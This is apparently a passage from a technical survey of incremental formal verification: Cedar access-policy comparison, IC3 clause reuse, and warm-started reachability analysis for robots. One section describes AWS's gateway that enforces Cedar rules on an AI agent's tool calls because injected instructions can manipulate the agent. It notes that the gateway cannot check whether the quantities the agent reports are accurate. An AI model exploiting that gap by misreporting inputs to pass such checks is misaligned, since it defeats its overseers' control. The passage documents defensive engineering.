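| Equivalent | The same requests | All facts about which requests get through |
| Less permissive | Only some of the old requests | "These requests never get through" |
| More permissive | All the old requests and others | "These requests always get through" |
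| Incomparable | Some new requests, but not all the old ones | Neither kind without a further check |

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* applies the comparison to a photo-sharing service. The original rule lets people view their own photos and any image file that isn't private. A developer splits it into three shorter rules, one for owners, one for image files and one that forbids access to private photos. The new version is less permissive, though it looks equivalent. Owners can no longer see their own private photos, because in Cedar a "forbid" overrides every "permit". Moving the privacy condition into the rule about image files restores equivalence.

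These results depend on the correctness of the program that translates access policies into formulas. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to prove the correctness of both that program and the code that turns a solver's answer back into a concrete request. The models took 158 hours of work and the proofs took 505. Building on these proofs, Torlak wrote five analyses used at AWS, including entailment and equivalence, and proved all five sound and complete in one working day.

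Developers have also had to update the proofs as Cedar itself changed. An early attempt in another proof language took about 8,000 lines to cover only part of Cedar and was fragile. The Lean version splits the main theorem into two general properties, which developers prove once for each basic operation and then reuse. Updating SymCert took eight days when Cedar added dates and times, four days when it added tags on users and resources, and a few minutes for a simpler extension. The proofs don't cover the SMT solver, which Torlak trusts, or the Rust translation of the Lean code that runs in production. Developers test the translation against the original every day with random inputs.

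### Limits on what an AI agent may do

AWS now uses Cedar to control AI agents, meaning language models that act by calling tools such as a refund system or a customer database. In its AgentCore service, a gateway between the agent and the tools blocks every call unless the Cedar rules allow it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the control has to sit outside the model because a language model's decisions are unpredictable and hidden instructions in its input can manipulate it.

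An administrator can describe the limits in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into Cedar rules, and an analysis looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contradict each other. A second analysis runs when the administrator attaches the rules to a gateway, and rejects the set if it contains such errors. The open-source Cedar tool can compare the rules with an earlier version.

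In AWS's example, the old rule allows a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include a limited-edition product. The amendment changes the exception to "unless they include a limited-edition product and the order exceeds 200 items". The extra condition narrows the exception, although it sounds stricter, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The comparison reports "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds.

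The comparison does not involve the language model. The gateway enforces the rules whatever the model does, so a proof about which calls the rules allow holds for any model, including a retrained one. But the proof covers only calls that pass through the gateway, and only their contents. For example, the agent supplies the order quantity in the discount rule. The gateway can refuse a quantity below 50, but it cannot check whether a reported quantity of 50 is accurate.

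### Whether access rules need proofs at all

Some practitioners doubt that access rules need formal proof. Kaushik (2022), then an undergraduate researcher and security intern, built a simplified imitation of Zelkova and argued in the talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* that formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". Kaushik still recommended using such tools before deployment, but warned that a verification is only as strong as its specification, and that broad specifications are hard to write as comparisons between access policies.

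Access rules are short but easy to get wrong. The 2018 Zelkova paper gives two access policies that differ only in the prefix "ForAllValues" on a condition about a message's source. Without the prefix, the message must come from the named source. Adding the prefix makes the condition apply only to messages that state a source, so anybody can send a message that doesn't state one. A search for suspicious wildcards would not distinguish the two policies. The investment firm Bridgewater told AWS that Zelkova lets its experts encode their understanding once and apply it everywhere, without slow human reviews. Stedi, a company outside Amazon, checks its own access policies with Z3.

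This is better evidence for using solvers than for how much they prevent. The testimonial comes from a customer and appears on the seller's website. Torlak gives more systematic evidence. The Cedar analyses were run on eight example applications published by Cedar's own developers, and they found possible mistakes in three. These were rules that other rules made redundant or ineffective, not demonstrated security holes. Still, a comparison takes a fraction of a second, so it does not have to catch many errors to be worth running. Kaushik's point about specifications is harder to answer, and Amazon largely conceded it by moving from user-written specifications to fixed questions and lists of findings.

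### How far the precedent carries

Zelkova and Cedar show that organisations can automatically check every amendment to a formal rule before it takes effect. They show much less about reusing proofs. Each comparison starts afresh from the two texts because doing so takes little computation, and the tools have no invariant to keep, such as the one that covered amendment B for the robot.

The checks take little compute because access rules have no dynamics. Whether a request is allowed depends on the request and on stored facts such as group membership, which the engine can look up. The engine needs no world model to predict what will happen next, and it has no learned component. By contrast, whether the robot may accelerate depends on where it will be several seconds later, so comparing the old and new limits could not settle amendment C.

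Cloud access policies lack dynamics only when each request is considered on its own. A Cedar rule that allows refunds below $500 also allows ten refunds of $499 in a row, unless the application supplies a running total for the rule to test. Some permitted actions also change permissions. A user who may assign roles to programs might assign a powerful role to a program they control and so gain access that no rule gave them directly. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, look for such sequences by treating the permissions as a system that moves between states and searching for a path to a forbidden state.

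## Model checking with invariants kept from earlier proofs

The search for multi-step attacks on cloud permissions is an example of model checking, which means deciding whether a system that moves from state to state can ever reach a forbidden one. When there are too many states to visit one by one, a model checker can prove safety with an inductive invariant, such as the robot's s ≥ 2.5. In general form, the three conditions on an invariant Inv are as follows, where Next describes the steps that the system can take and Inv⁺ means that Inv still holds after the step:

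- Start condition: Init ⇒ Inv
- Step condition: Inv ∧ Next ⇒ Inv⁺
- Safety condition: Inv ⇒ Safe

The specification appears only in the safety condition. If an amendment doesn't change the system, the start and step conditions stay proved, and one solver query may be enough to prove the new safety condition, as it was for amendment B. For amendment C the query failed, but s ≥ 2.5 is still proved for the unchanged robot. If the old policy had satisfied C, a search for a stronger invariant could have started from that fact.

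Skipping the step condition saves the most time when the policy is a neural network. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, found that checking this condition directly timed out after an hour for every network they tried larger than two layers of 56 neurons. They split the condition in two using a "bridge", an intermediate statement about which outputs the network gives in which states. A neural network verifier proves that the network satisfies the bridge, and an SMT solver proves that the environment then preserves the invariant. With the split, checking networks of up to two layers of 1,024 neurons took seconds. The proof about the network doesn't depend on the environment, so it also remains valid when the world model changes, although the old bridge may be too coarse for the new environment.

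### How IC3 finds an invariant

Zhou and Tripakis check an invariant that somebody has already proposed. *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (Feldman, Immerman and colleagues, 2020) examines how hard it is to find one. The paper considers algorithms that learn about a system only by asking whether a single step can lead from one set of states to another. It proves that any such algorithm needs exponentially many questions in the worst case, even with unlimited computing power between questions.

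Hardware engineers often succeed with an algorithm called IC3, also known as property-directed reachability (PDR). *Beyond Lemma Sharing* (Vlačić, 2026) describes it as a core component of most modern tools for checking hardware safety, including rIC3, which won the 2025 Hardware Model Checking Competition.

In a small example, a robot arm stands inside a fence with a door. The arm can start moving only if the door is locked, and it can stop at any time. The door can unlock only if the arm is still, open only if it is unlocked, and lock only if it is closed. The door can close at any time. One of these actions happens at each step. At the start, the door is closed and locked, and the arm is still. The specification requires that the arm never move while the door is open.

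This is true but not inductive. If the door were open with its lock engaged, and the arm were still, the specification would hold and the arm could start at the next step. IC3 has to discover that the system never gets into such a state. It keeps a sequence of frames F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, where F₀ is the set of initial states and each Fᵢ over-approximates the states that the system can reach in at most i steps. A frame is a list of clauses, which are short "or" statements such as "the door is closed or the arm is still". The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

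1. Look for a bad state in the newest frame.
2. Block it by showing that no state in the previous frame leads to it in one step. If some state does, block that one first, one frame earlier. A chain that goes all the way back to an initial state is a real violation.
3. Generalise. Drop details from the description of the blocked state for as long as what remains excludes the initial states and is still unreachable in one step from the previous frame. The negation of what remains is a new clause.
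4. When the newest frame contains no bad state, add an empty frame and push forward every clause that one more step preserves.
5. Stop when two neighbouring frames are the same. That frame is an inductive invariant.

For the arm, the first bad state has the door open and unlocked and the arm moving. The system can't open the door in one step because it must unlock the door first, so generalisation may reduce this state to "the door is open" and produce the clause "the door is closed". That clause holds for one step but fails after two, so it can't be pushed beyond F₁. When the bad state reappears in F₂, it has a predecessor in F₁, with the arm moving and the door closed but unlocked. Blocking this predecessor gives "the arm is still or the door is locked", which every later push preserves. The next round adds "the door is closed or unlocked". Together the two clauses imply the specification,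 because the door must be locked when the arm is moving, and closed when it is locked. No step breaks either clause, so the frames stop changing.

Real searches are far longer. *AutoINV* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a plain IC3 run that needed 12 million solver queries and 2.3 hours to prove one property of a circuit with 204 registers. If a neural policy made each query take a second, 12 million queries would take about 140 days.

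### A new property of the same system

The clauses in a finished invariant hold in every state the system can reach, whichever property prompted the search. If only the specification changes, the checker can therefore add all of them to every frame of a new search. Sometimes no search is necessary. For example, if an amendment to the arm's specification forbids movement while the door is unlocked, a stored clause already rules out that movement.

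Clauses that never advanced past an early frame need more care. For the arm, "the door is closed" holds for only one step, so a checker that loaded it as a permanent fact would miss every violation involving an open door.

In *Efficient Verification of Multi-Property Designs (The Benefit of Wrong Assumptions)*, Goldberg, Güdemann and colleagues (2017) measured how much the clauses from one property's proof help in proving the next. They did not change a specification, but proving a second property of the same design is the same task as proving a property added by a specification change. Their tool writes the clauses from each proof to a file and loads the file before starting the next. They ran it on eight contest designs whose properties all hold, and reuse gave better results on seven. For a design with 630 properties, the tool proved them all in 1.9 hours with reuse, but without it still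 had 505 to prove when they stopped it after ten hours. For another design, with 340 properties, reuse cut the time from 2.7 hours to about 12 minutes.

The eighth design had only five properties. The tool proved all five in 15 minutes without reuse, but with reuse it ran for 2.9 hours and failed to prove one. Checking the properties in a different order fixed this, which suggests that the old clauses had happened to lead the search in an unproductive direction.

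Reusing clauses from an earlier proof can slow a new search even when the property is the same. Zhou and colleagues took an invariant that proved a property and loaded 10, 20 or 40 per cent of its clauses into a new search for a proof of that property, and the search was slower each time. Every loaded clause adds work when the checker tries to push it forward, and also influences which bad state the solver returns next. AutoINV therefore loads clauses selectively. It generates simple helper properties, such as an upper limit on a loop counter, and ranks them by how often their variables appeared in the states that were hard to block in the last failed attempt. It then proves the most promising helpers and loads their clauses. On three designs used for tuning, this made the proofs between 1.19 and 6.05 times faster. On a larger design, AutoINV finished in 322 seconds, while plain IC3 ran out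 of time.

An operator can run a search with the old clauses alongside one without them, much as AWS runs its solvers in parallel. This uses extra processors but keeps a bad set of clauses from delaying the result. Vlačić notes that contest entrants already run several configurations of IC3 side by side, because its running time on the same problem varies so much between them.

### When the system has changed as well

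Amendment C requires a new policy, which changes the step condition. How much of the old proof still holds depends on whether the new policy allows more behavior or less. Suppose the robot now brakes at s = 3.1 instead of 2.5. The old policy already allowed full braking at any time, so the old proof covers everything the new robot does. As long as the robot doesn't start from any new states, s ≥ 2.5 remains true, but the proof of C still needs the stronger s ≥ 3.1.

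Blankestijn and Laarman (2023), in *Incremental Property Directed Reachability*, call a system "constrained" if a change removes possible steps or initial states and adds none. They show that all the frames from the old search stay valid for a constrained system. If the change adds steps or initial states, the checker has to test each clause again, unless someone can prove that the old and new versions behave identically.

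*Incremental Formal Verification of Hardware*, by Chockler, Ivrii and colleagues, gives a procedure for finding the largest set of stored clauses that is still inductive. The procedure first deletes any clause that is false in some initial state. It then uses a solver to search for a step from a state that satisfies all the remaining clauses to one that violates at least one of them. It deletes the violated clauses and repeats the search until no such step exists.

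Suppose the arm's engineers fit an emergency release that can unlock the door at any time, even while the arm is moving. The store holds three clauses:

- the arm is still or the door is locked;
- the door is closed or unlocked;
- the door is closed or the arm is still (the specification itself).

In the first pass, the solver finds that the release can unlock the door while the arm is moving, so the clause "the arm is still or the door is locked" is deleted. The specification is kept in this pass because the solver could still assume that clause, which implies that the door is locked and can't open while the arm is moving. In the second pass, the solver can no longer assume the clause, and it finds a state where the arm is moving and the door is closed but unlocked. The door can then open, which violates the specification, so the specification is deleted too. Only "the door is closed or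 unlocked" remains. If the engineers make the release stop the arm in the same step, all three clauses are kept and no further search is needed.

Bradley's *Understanding IC3* gives an even smaller example of invariants that depend on each other. A program starts with x = y = 1 and repeatedly replaces both numbers with their sum. Neither x ≥ 0 nor y ≥ 1 is inductive alone, since a negative value of the other variable could break it, but the two are inductive together. A change that breaks one therefore also invalidates the proof of the other.

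With the emergency release, the lost specification was false, but a true one can also be lost. *Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation* (2016) describes a similar procedure for programs, called Houdini, and gives an example in which it deletes a true condition because the list lacks two others that the condition depends on. A dropped clause is therefore unproved, and the checker still has to run IC3, starting from the remaining clauses, to determine whether the property holds.

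The order of deletion doesn't affect the result. Chockler and colleagues point out that the union of two inductive sets of clauses is also inductive, so there is exactly one largest inductive set. The procedure never deletes a member of this set, because its members are enough to preserve one another. The stored clauses don't have to be correct, because the procedure accepts any list of clauses and keeps only those it can prove, assuming the solver has no bugs. The clauses can even come from a language model. *CIll* (2026) uses one to propose invariants, and *Agentic-IC3* (2026) adds a clause to a frame only after checking that it holds initially and that one step from the previous frame can't break it.

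### What the reuse saves

Chockler and colleagues tested their method on 721 contest benchmarks. For unchanged designs, confirming the stored proofs and counterexamples took 403 seconds in total, compared with 30,597 for the original runs. They then altered about 1 per cent of the logic gates at random. Reusing results from the original designs made verifying the altered ones only 1.35 times faster than starting afresh, while the speedup in the reverse direction was 3 times. Most of these benchmarks take under a second, so the totals mainly reflect the hard ones.

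Their second test used a real IBM design with 17 properties, in single-thread and eight-thread versions. Reusing clauses from the eight-thread version cut the total time for the single-thread version from 36,605 seconds to 11,710. Yet 11 of the 17 properties took longer than before. One rose from 77 seconds to 863 and another from 2,330 to 3,336, while a third fell from 13,823 seconds to 2. They attribute slowdowns to the time needed to analyse stored data when a property is nearly trivial, but that hardly explains the slowdown for the property that originally took 2,330 seconds. An operator who rechecks a whole specification can expect to save time on balance, but the saving is less certain when rechecking a single clause of it.

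Blankestijn and Laarman found a similar spread when they tested reuse on a puzzle about the least memory needed to evaluate a circuit. Removing memory constrains the system, while adding memory gives it new steps. When they removed memory bit by bit, their tool was faster with reuse than without it on 11 of 14 circuits, often taking half the time or less, but on one circuit the time rose from 20 seconds to 111. When they added memory, reuse was faster on seven circuits and slower on seven. On one of the slower circuits, the time rose from 152 seconds to 211 even though more than 60 per cent of the clauses carried over, so the share of clauses that survive is a poor measure of the time saved. On several of the larger circuits, an existing checker without reuse was faster than their tool with it.

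Failures can be reused too, since a run that violates the old specification also violates any tightened version. To reuse failures when the system changes, Chockler and colleagues store each violation as a sequence of partly described states, then use one solver query per state to check whether the new system still has a run that fits the description.

### Proofs that assume the other requirements

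When a specification has many requirements, a checker can make each proof easier by assuming the others. Goldberg and colleagues call a proof "local" if it considers only runs in which every requirement held until the step being checked. Although these proofs assume one another, the method is sound if the checker proves every requirement this way. If a run violated any requirement, there would be a first step at which one failed. All of them would have held until then, so the run would contradict the local proof of the one that failed.

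In one example, a counter should return to zero when it reaches 128, but because of a bug it does so only while a request signal is on. One requirement is that the signal is always on, which is false, and another is that the counter never exceeds 128. Without assumptions, a checker has to follow the counter all the way up to find the violation. This took PDR 1,278 seconds for an 18-bit version of the counter, and for a 20-bit version PDR found nothing within an hour. The local proof that the counter stays within its limit assumes that the signal is on. It takes 0.02 seconds at any size, because the counter always resets under that assumption. The proof shows that the counter can overrun only after the signal requirement has failed, so the engineers know what to fix first.

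The method helped most on designs with broken requirements. On one design with 897 requirements, local checking settled all of them in 550 seconds, while checking without assumptions left 698 unresolved after ten hours. On six of the eight designs whose requirements all hold, the method made little difference.

Local proofs also remain valid when an amendment adds or deletes a requirement, provided the system stays the same. The proof of an added requirement can assume the existing requirements. After a deletion, the remaining proofs can still assume the deleted requirement, because the old proofs together establish that the system satisfies it.

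This changes once engineers use the new freedom. Take a simpler robot that starts at rest to the right of 7 and brakes fully whenever it is moving left at position p ≤ 7. Its specification requires p > 2 and a speed of at most 3. The local proof of the position rule assumes the speed rule. From a speed of 3 the robot needs a distance of 4.5 to stop, so it never gets below p = 2.5. If an amendment deletes the speed limit, the existing robot is as safe as before. But suppose the engineers then retrain it to drive faster, and it reaches the braking point at a speed of 4. It now needs a distance of 8 to stop and ends up at p = −1. The position rule and the braking rule have not changed, but the proof connecting them no longer holds because it relied on the speed limit.

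The operator therefore has to record which requirements each local proof assumed, and must stop assuming a deleted one as soon as the policy changes. Goldberg and colleagues also avoid assuming properties that engineers expect to fail. The engineers may still be able to keep some of the new freedom. The position proof works for any speed below about 3.16, so they could keep a limit of 3.1 as an internal requirement, prove that the retrained robot respects it, and assume it in the position proof.

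## Reachable sets after the unsafe region is redrawn

For a robot or a vehicle, a safety specification often defines an unsafe region, the set of states that the system must never enter. In the running example, the robot's unsafe region is p ≤ 2, and amendment C enlarges it to p ≤ 3. Reachability analysis checks such specifications by computing sets of states, working either forward or backward. A forward reachable set contains every state the system can reach from its starting states. A backward reachable set contains every state from which no controller can guarantee that the system stays out of the unsafe region.

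The forward set depends on the starting states, the policy and the world model, so it stays valid when an amendment redraws the unsafe region. The backward set has to be updated because it depends on the unsafe region.

### Forward sets need only a new intersection test

Fan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, split forward analysis into two parts. They compute the states each vehicle could reach over the next few time steps, then test whether those states respect fixed limits and whether the car's possible positions overlap any other vehicle's. If an amendment changes the limits, only the tests have to run again.

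The tests can raise false alarms, because the computed sets are usually over-approximations. Suppose the robot receives a command to stop while it is at p = 5.2 or further right and moving left at a speed of at most 2. Under full braking it travels at most 2 further, so p never falls below 3.2. A simple forward analysis advances in time steps of length h and treats the robot as moving at its highest speed in each step for the whole of that step. With h = 1, the computed distance is 2 in the first step and 1 in the second, which gives p ≥ 2.2. This bound is enough to verify the original limit of 2 but not amendment B's 2.3 or amendment C's 3, although the robot respects both.

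Shorter steps remove the false alarms. The bound is 3.2 − h, so h = 0.5 is enough to prove B and h = 0.125 is enough to prove C. Only starting positions between 5.2 and 6 need shorter steps, because a robot that starts to the right of 6 clears the limit of 3 even with h = 1.

### The value function behind a backward set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes backward sets using a margin function l(x), the distance from state x to the unsafe region, which is negative inside the region. For the robot's original rule, l is p − 2. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it starts at x, with the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances:

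V(x) = max_u min_d min_τ l(x(τ))

Here u is the control over time, d is a disturbance such as wind, and x(τ) is the state at time τ. If V(x) is positive, some control strategy keeps the system out of the unsafe region forever. The backward set consists of the states where V(x) is zero or less.

No disturbances act on the robot, and its best control is full braking. Its margin is smallest at the stopping point s, so V = s − 2 under the original rule and V = s − 3 under amendment C.

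For most systems there is no such formula, and a computer has to find V on a grid of states using a recursion:

V₀(x) = l(x)

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ l(x), max_u min_d Vₖ(x′) }

In the recursion, u and d apply for one short time step, and x′ is the state at the end of that step. Vₖ is therefore the smallest margin over the next k steps. The computation has converged when another step no longer changes the function.

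The converged function V also provides a controller. The system may apply any control while V is positive, but at the boundary it has to apply the one that maximises V. The result therefore shows which states any policy has to avoid and how to avoid them, but unlike a forward set, it doesn't show whether the existing policy is safe.

### Starting from the old solution

After an amendment, the standard method discards the old value function and begins again from the new margin function. Warm-starting runs the same recursion with the new margin function but uses the old converged function as V₀. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, proved two theorems about the converged result:

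- For any starting function, the result is conservative. It is nowhere above the true new value, so it may label a safe state unsafe but never the reverse.
- If the starting function is nowhere below the true new value, the result is exact.

Both follow because the recursion preserves order. If one function is nowhere above another, that remains true after each step. Taking the minimum with l brings any starting function to l or lower in the first step, so from then on it can't rise above the standard computation, which starts at l. The recursion also leaves the true value function unchanged, so a function that starts at or above the true value can't fall below it.

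If an amendment enlarges the unsafe region, no state's margin increases, so no state's true value increases. The old value function is then at least as high as the new one at every state, and warm-starting from it gives the exact result. For example, under amendment C the old value s − 2 is above the new value s − 3. If the unsafe region shrinks, the old function can be too low, as with amendment A, where the new value is s − 1. The theorems then guarantee only a conservative result. The same is true when an obstacle moves, because the unsafe region grows in one place and shrinks in another.

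If the starting function V₀ is too low, the recursion can get stuck. For example, if V₀ is −1 everywhere, every possible next state also has the value −1, so the recursion never raises any value and labels every state unsafe. Herbert and colleagues constructed a similar failure but had difficulty finding such cases. Almost all their starting functions, including one made from randomly placed circles, led to the exact answer.

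### Results taken before convergence

The table shows values for one state of the robot, p = 4.5 and v = −2, for which s = 2.5. Each row gives the value after the recursion has covered a certain length of time.

| Time covered | C, standard start | C, warm start | A, standard start | A, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 2.625 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
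| 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Under amendment C, the value is still positive when the recursion has covered 0.5 units of time. This is correct because the robot can stay above 3 for that long, but no control can prevent it from reaching 3 after one unit. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* that a positive value taken before convergence guarantees safety only for the time covered. An operator who stopped the computation early could therefore treat a state as safe when failure is unavoidable from it.

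Under amendment A, the warm-started values never exceed the true value of 1.5, so the operator can stop the computation at any time and still have a sound result. Finishing it is not urgent, because it only recovers the extra freedom that the amendment allows.

After a tightening, the old value function may serve as a stopgap. Tonkens and colleagues note that once a value function has converged, the right control can keep the system inside any set of the form V(x) ≥ β. If β is high enough that the set avoids the new unsafe region, the set is safe under the new rule without further recursion. For amendment C, any β above 1 works, and together these sets cover every state with s > 3, which is exactly the new safe set. They cover all of it because the boundary moved by the same amount everywhere. A new obstacle in open space, where the old values are high, could require a β so high that few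 or no states remain.

For such cases, Tonkens and colleagues offer a two-phase method. In the first phase, the recursion can only lower values, and it runs until it finds a set that the system can stay inside. In the second, it can raise values again to recover safe states that the first phase excluded. If nothing else changes in the meantime, the number of unsafe states labelled safe never rises.

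No method can keep a system safe if it is already in a doomed state when the amendment takes effect. The robot in the table is in such a state under amendment C, so the operator would have to bring it to a state with s > 3 before the amendment takes effect.

### How much time warm-starting saves

The table also shows that warm-starting doesn't always save time. For amendment C, both computations must cover two units of time, because the robot takes that long to stop and the old function contains no information about the new limit. For amendment A, the warm start takes longer, because the recursion can raise the value only by finding runs in which the robot stops and then moves far enough to the right.

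Herbert and colleagues measured the same pattern on a system with the robot's dynamics. Warm-starting cut the time from 6.4 seconds to 6.0 when they enlarged the unsafe region, but raised it from 6.0 seconds to 9.3 when they shrank the region. The biggest saving, from 21.4 seconds to 7.7, came when they changed the world model by making the disturbances stronger. They report that warm-starting was 1.6 times faster on average, which matches the mean over the four cases where the theorems guarantee an exact result. The mean over all eight cases is about 1.2.

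Later work combined warm-starting with other ways to reduce computation. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) updated the safe set of a simulated quadcopter with ten state variables after its disturbance limits changed. A full grid would have needed about 10¹⁷ points, so they split the model into three independent parts. Recomputing these from scratch took 3.1 hours, and warm-starting took 22 minutes. Solving on a coarse grid first, then using that solution to start the fine one, took 2 minutes.

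For small systems, faster hardware and software have made reuse less important. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, recompute the backward set from scratch on a single graphics processor. A standard problem with three state variables takes 9 milliseconds. One with four takes 16 milliseconds on a coarse grid of 31 points per variable and 0.22 seconds with 51 points per variable. A fifth variable would multiply the number of points by another 51, which implies at least 11 seconds. They advise treating a thin band along the computed boundary as uncertain, because rounding can change how states there are labelled. The theorems apply to the exact recursion, so an operator who relies on a grid should keep some distance from the boundary.

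### Updating only part of the grid

A new obstacle usually changes the value function only nearby, so much of the grid can keep its old values. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal et al., 2019) presents a local update for a robot that treats all unseen space as an obstacle, so the unsafe region shrinks whenever its sensors reveal free space. The method starts with the new margin function in the newly free states and the old value function everywhere else. It then updates the newly free states and their neighbours, drops states whose values have stopped changing, adds the neighbours of the rest, and repeats until there are no states left to update.

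One experiment compared three methods on a simulated car with three state variables, using two sensors and two route planners. Full recomputation took 21 to 52 seconds on average, warm-starting over the whole grid took 4 to 26, and local updates took 0.6 to 1.2. The local updates wrongly labelled at most about 0.5 per cent of states as unsafe.

HJ-Patch, a method from Tonkens and colleagues, handles newly seen obstacles by lowering the old values to the new margins where necessary, then updating only states near the safe set's boundary whose values are still falling. It can't raise values, so it doesn't help when the unsafe region shrinks. In a simulation where a ground robot discovered obstacles as it drove, HJ-Patch ran on an ordinary processor and avoided collisions in nine runs out of ten. Recomputing from scratch was too slow and led to collisions. In a hardware test of a related method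 that updates the whole grid, a quadcopter avoided a hidden obstacle in all ten trials, but hit it every time without sensor updates. The sensors in these trials were simulated, and the method has so far worked during operation only on systems with up to four state variables.

Computing a separate value function for each obstacle and taking the lowest value in each state is unsound. A vehicle that can't stop may be able to avoid one obstacle by steering left and another by steering right, but not both at once. Tonkens and colleagues found this error between two obstacles, and it caused collisions in their simulation. Clauses about a fixed policy can be proved separately because the policy behaves the same way in each proof, but separate backward sets may rely on different controls. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that a single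 solution can cover every obstacle of the same shape and dynamics, but the separate safety conditions still have to be combined.

### One function for many possible amendments

If engineers know in advance what might change, they can compute the value function for every version at once. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) treats each changeable quantity as an extra state variable that stays constant during a run. For the robot, the position limit β would become a third variable, and the function V(p, v; β) = s − β would cover amendments A, B and C. After an amendment, the operator only has to insert the new value of β.

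Extra variables make a grid larger, so Borquez and colleagues use DeepReach, which trains a neural network to approximate the value function. Their largest example has nine state variables for three vehicles, plus three parameters that set how close each pair may come. A network for a smaller problem took 75 minutes to train. They give no formal guarantee for the learned sets.

The parameters a network accepts as input are fixed when training begins, so a network trained for various collision distances can't account for an obstacle with a new shape. Newer networks accept more general descriptions. *HJRNO* (2025) handles varied obstacle shapes and produces a result in about a millisecond, and *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) takes a whole obstacle map as input.

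Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, use only the obstacles near the robot as input. They cap the margin at a constant δ, which leaves the safe set unchanged. If the robot's speed is at most v and the analysis covers a time τ, an obstacle more than vτ + δ away provably cannot affect the capped value. With a top speed of 2 metres per second, a period of 3 seconds and a cap of 0.5 metres, this distance is 6.5 metres, so adding an obstacle 7 metres away does not change the capped value at the robot's current state.

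The answers from the network itself are less certain. DeepReach's training penalises errors in both directions equally, so the network can label unsafe states safe, as *ConDR* (2026) points out. Jang and Xiao instead train their network to label as many states safe as possible while penalising violations of a condition that would keep its values below the true ones. In their tests, almost no simulated runs from states labelled safe ended in a collision. But the condition is a training target, and they do not claim the trained network satisfies it everywhere.

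Statistical checks can limit the remaining risk. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses sampled states to find a safety margin. With a chosen confidence, at most a chosen fraction of the states labelled safe under that margin are actually unsafe. This bound applies to the problem the samples came from, so an operator would need new samples after redrawing the unsafe region.

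If the system is small enough for a grid, the operator can run a stronger check by starting the grid recursion from the network's answer and running it to convergence. The conservative guarantee of Herbert and colleagues holds for any starting function. Apart from the grid's numerical error, then, errors in the network may slow the computation or make the result too cautious, but they can't make it unsafe.

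## Barrier certificates after the unsafe region is redrawn

A value function gives the best achievable margin for every state, which is why it takes so much computation. A barrier certificate only has to separate the states that the system can reach under one particular policy from the unsafe ones. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- Start condition: B ≤ 0 in every starting state.
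- Separation condition: B > 0 in every unsafe state.
- Step condition: if B ≤ 0 now, then B ≤ 0 after the next step.

A barrier certificate B must meet the conditions on an inductive invariant, applied to B ≤ 0. Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* that the states where B ≤ 0 over-approximate the reachable set. As with other invariants, redrawing the unsafe region leaves the start and step conditions proved, so only separation has to be checked again.

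One barrier certificate for the robot is B = 2.4 − s, where s is the stopping point. It meets the start and step conditions for the same reasons as the invariant s ≥ 2.5. Since s is never greater than p, B is at least 2.4 − p. B is therefore at least 0.4 in the original unsafe region, where p ≤ 2. In the redrawn unsafe regions, it is at least 1.4 under amendment A and at least 0.1 under amendment B, so the certificate remains valid for both. Under amendment C, the unsafe region includes a robot at rest at p = 3, where B is −0.6, so the certificate fails.

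The separation condition can fail even when the policy obeys the new rule. Suppose an amendment raised the limit to 2.45. A robot at rest at 2.42 would then be in the unsafe region with B = −0.02, but the function 2.48 − s meets all three conditions for the same policy. In such cases engineers can also train a new certificate from scratch without changing the policy. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) tests this on 13 systems with up to nine state variables, using a training loss that guarantees a valid certificate once it reaches zero. For amendment C, no function meets all three conditions, because the old policy breaks the new rule.

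### When a looser rule breaks the certificate

Many tools use a stronger step condition than the one above. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, fix a number λ between 0 and 1 and require

B(x′) ≤ λB(x) for every state x outside the unsafe region,

where x′ is the state that follows x under the policy. If B(x) is zero or negative, so is B(x′), and the safety argument goes through as before. This form makes it easier to search for B, because the states where the inequality must hold don't depend on B itself. They do depend on the unsafe region, though. When an amendment shrinks that region, the inequality has to hold in states that used to be exempt.

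Suppose a cart can stand at four places on a ramp, numbered from 0 at the bottom to 3 at the top. It starts at 3, and its policy keeps it there. From place 2 it would climb back to 3, but from place 1 it would slide down to 0 and stay there. The old rule forbids places 0 and 1. A certificate with λ = 1 is:

| Place | Next place | B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |

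Now suppose an amendment forbids only place 0. Place 1 is no longer exempt from the inequality, which holds there only if 2 ≤ λ, and no allowed λ is that large. A checker would reject the certificate, even though the new rule is looser and the cart never leaves the top of the ramp.

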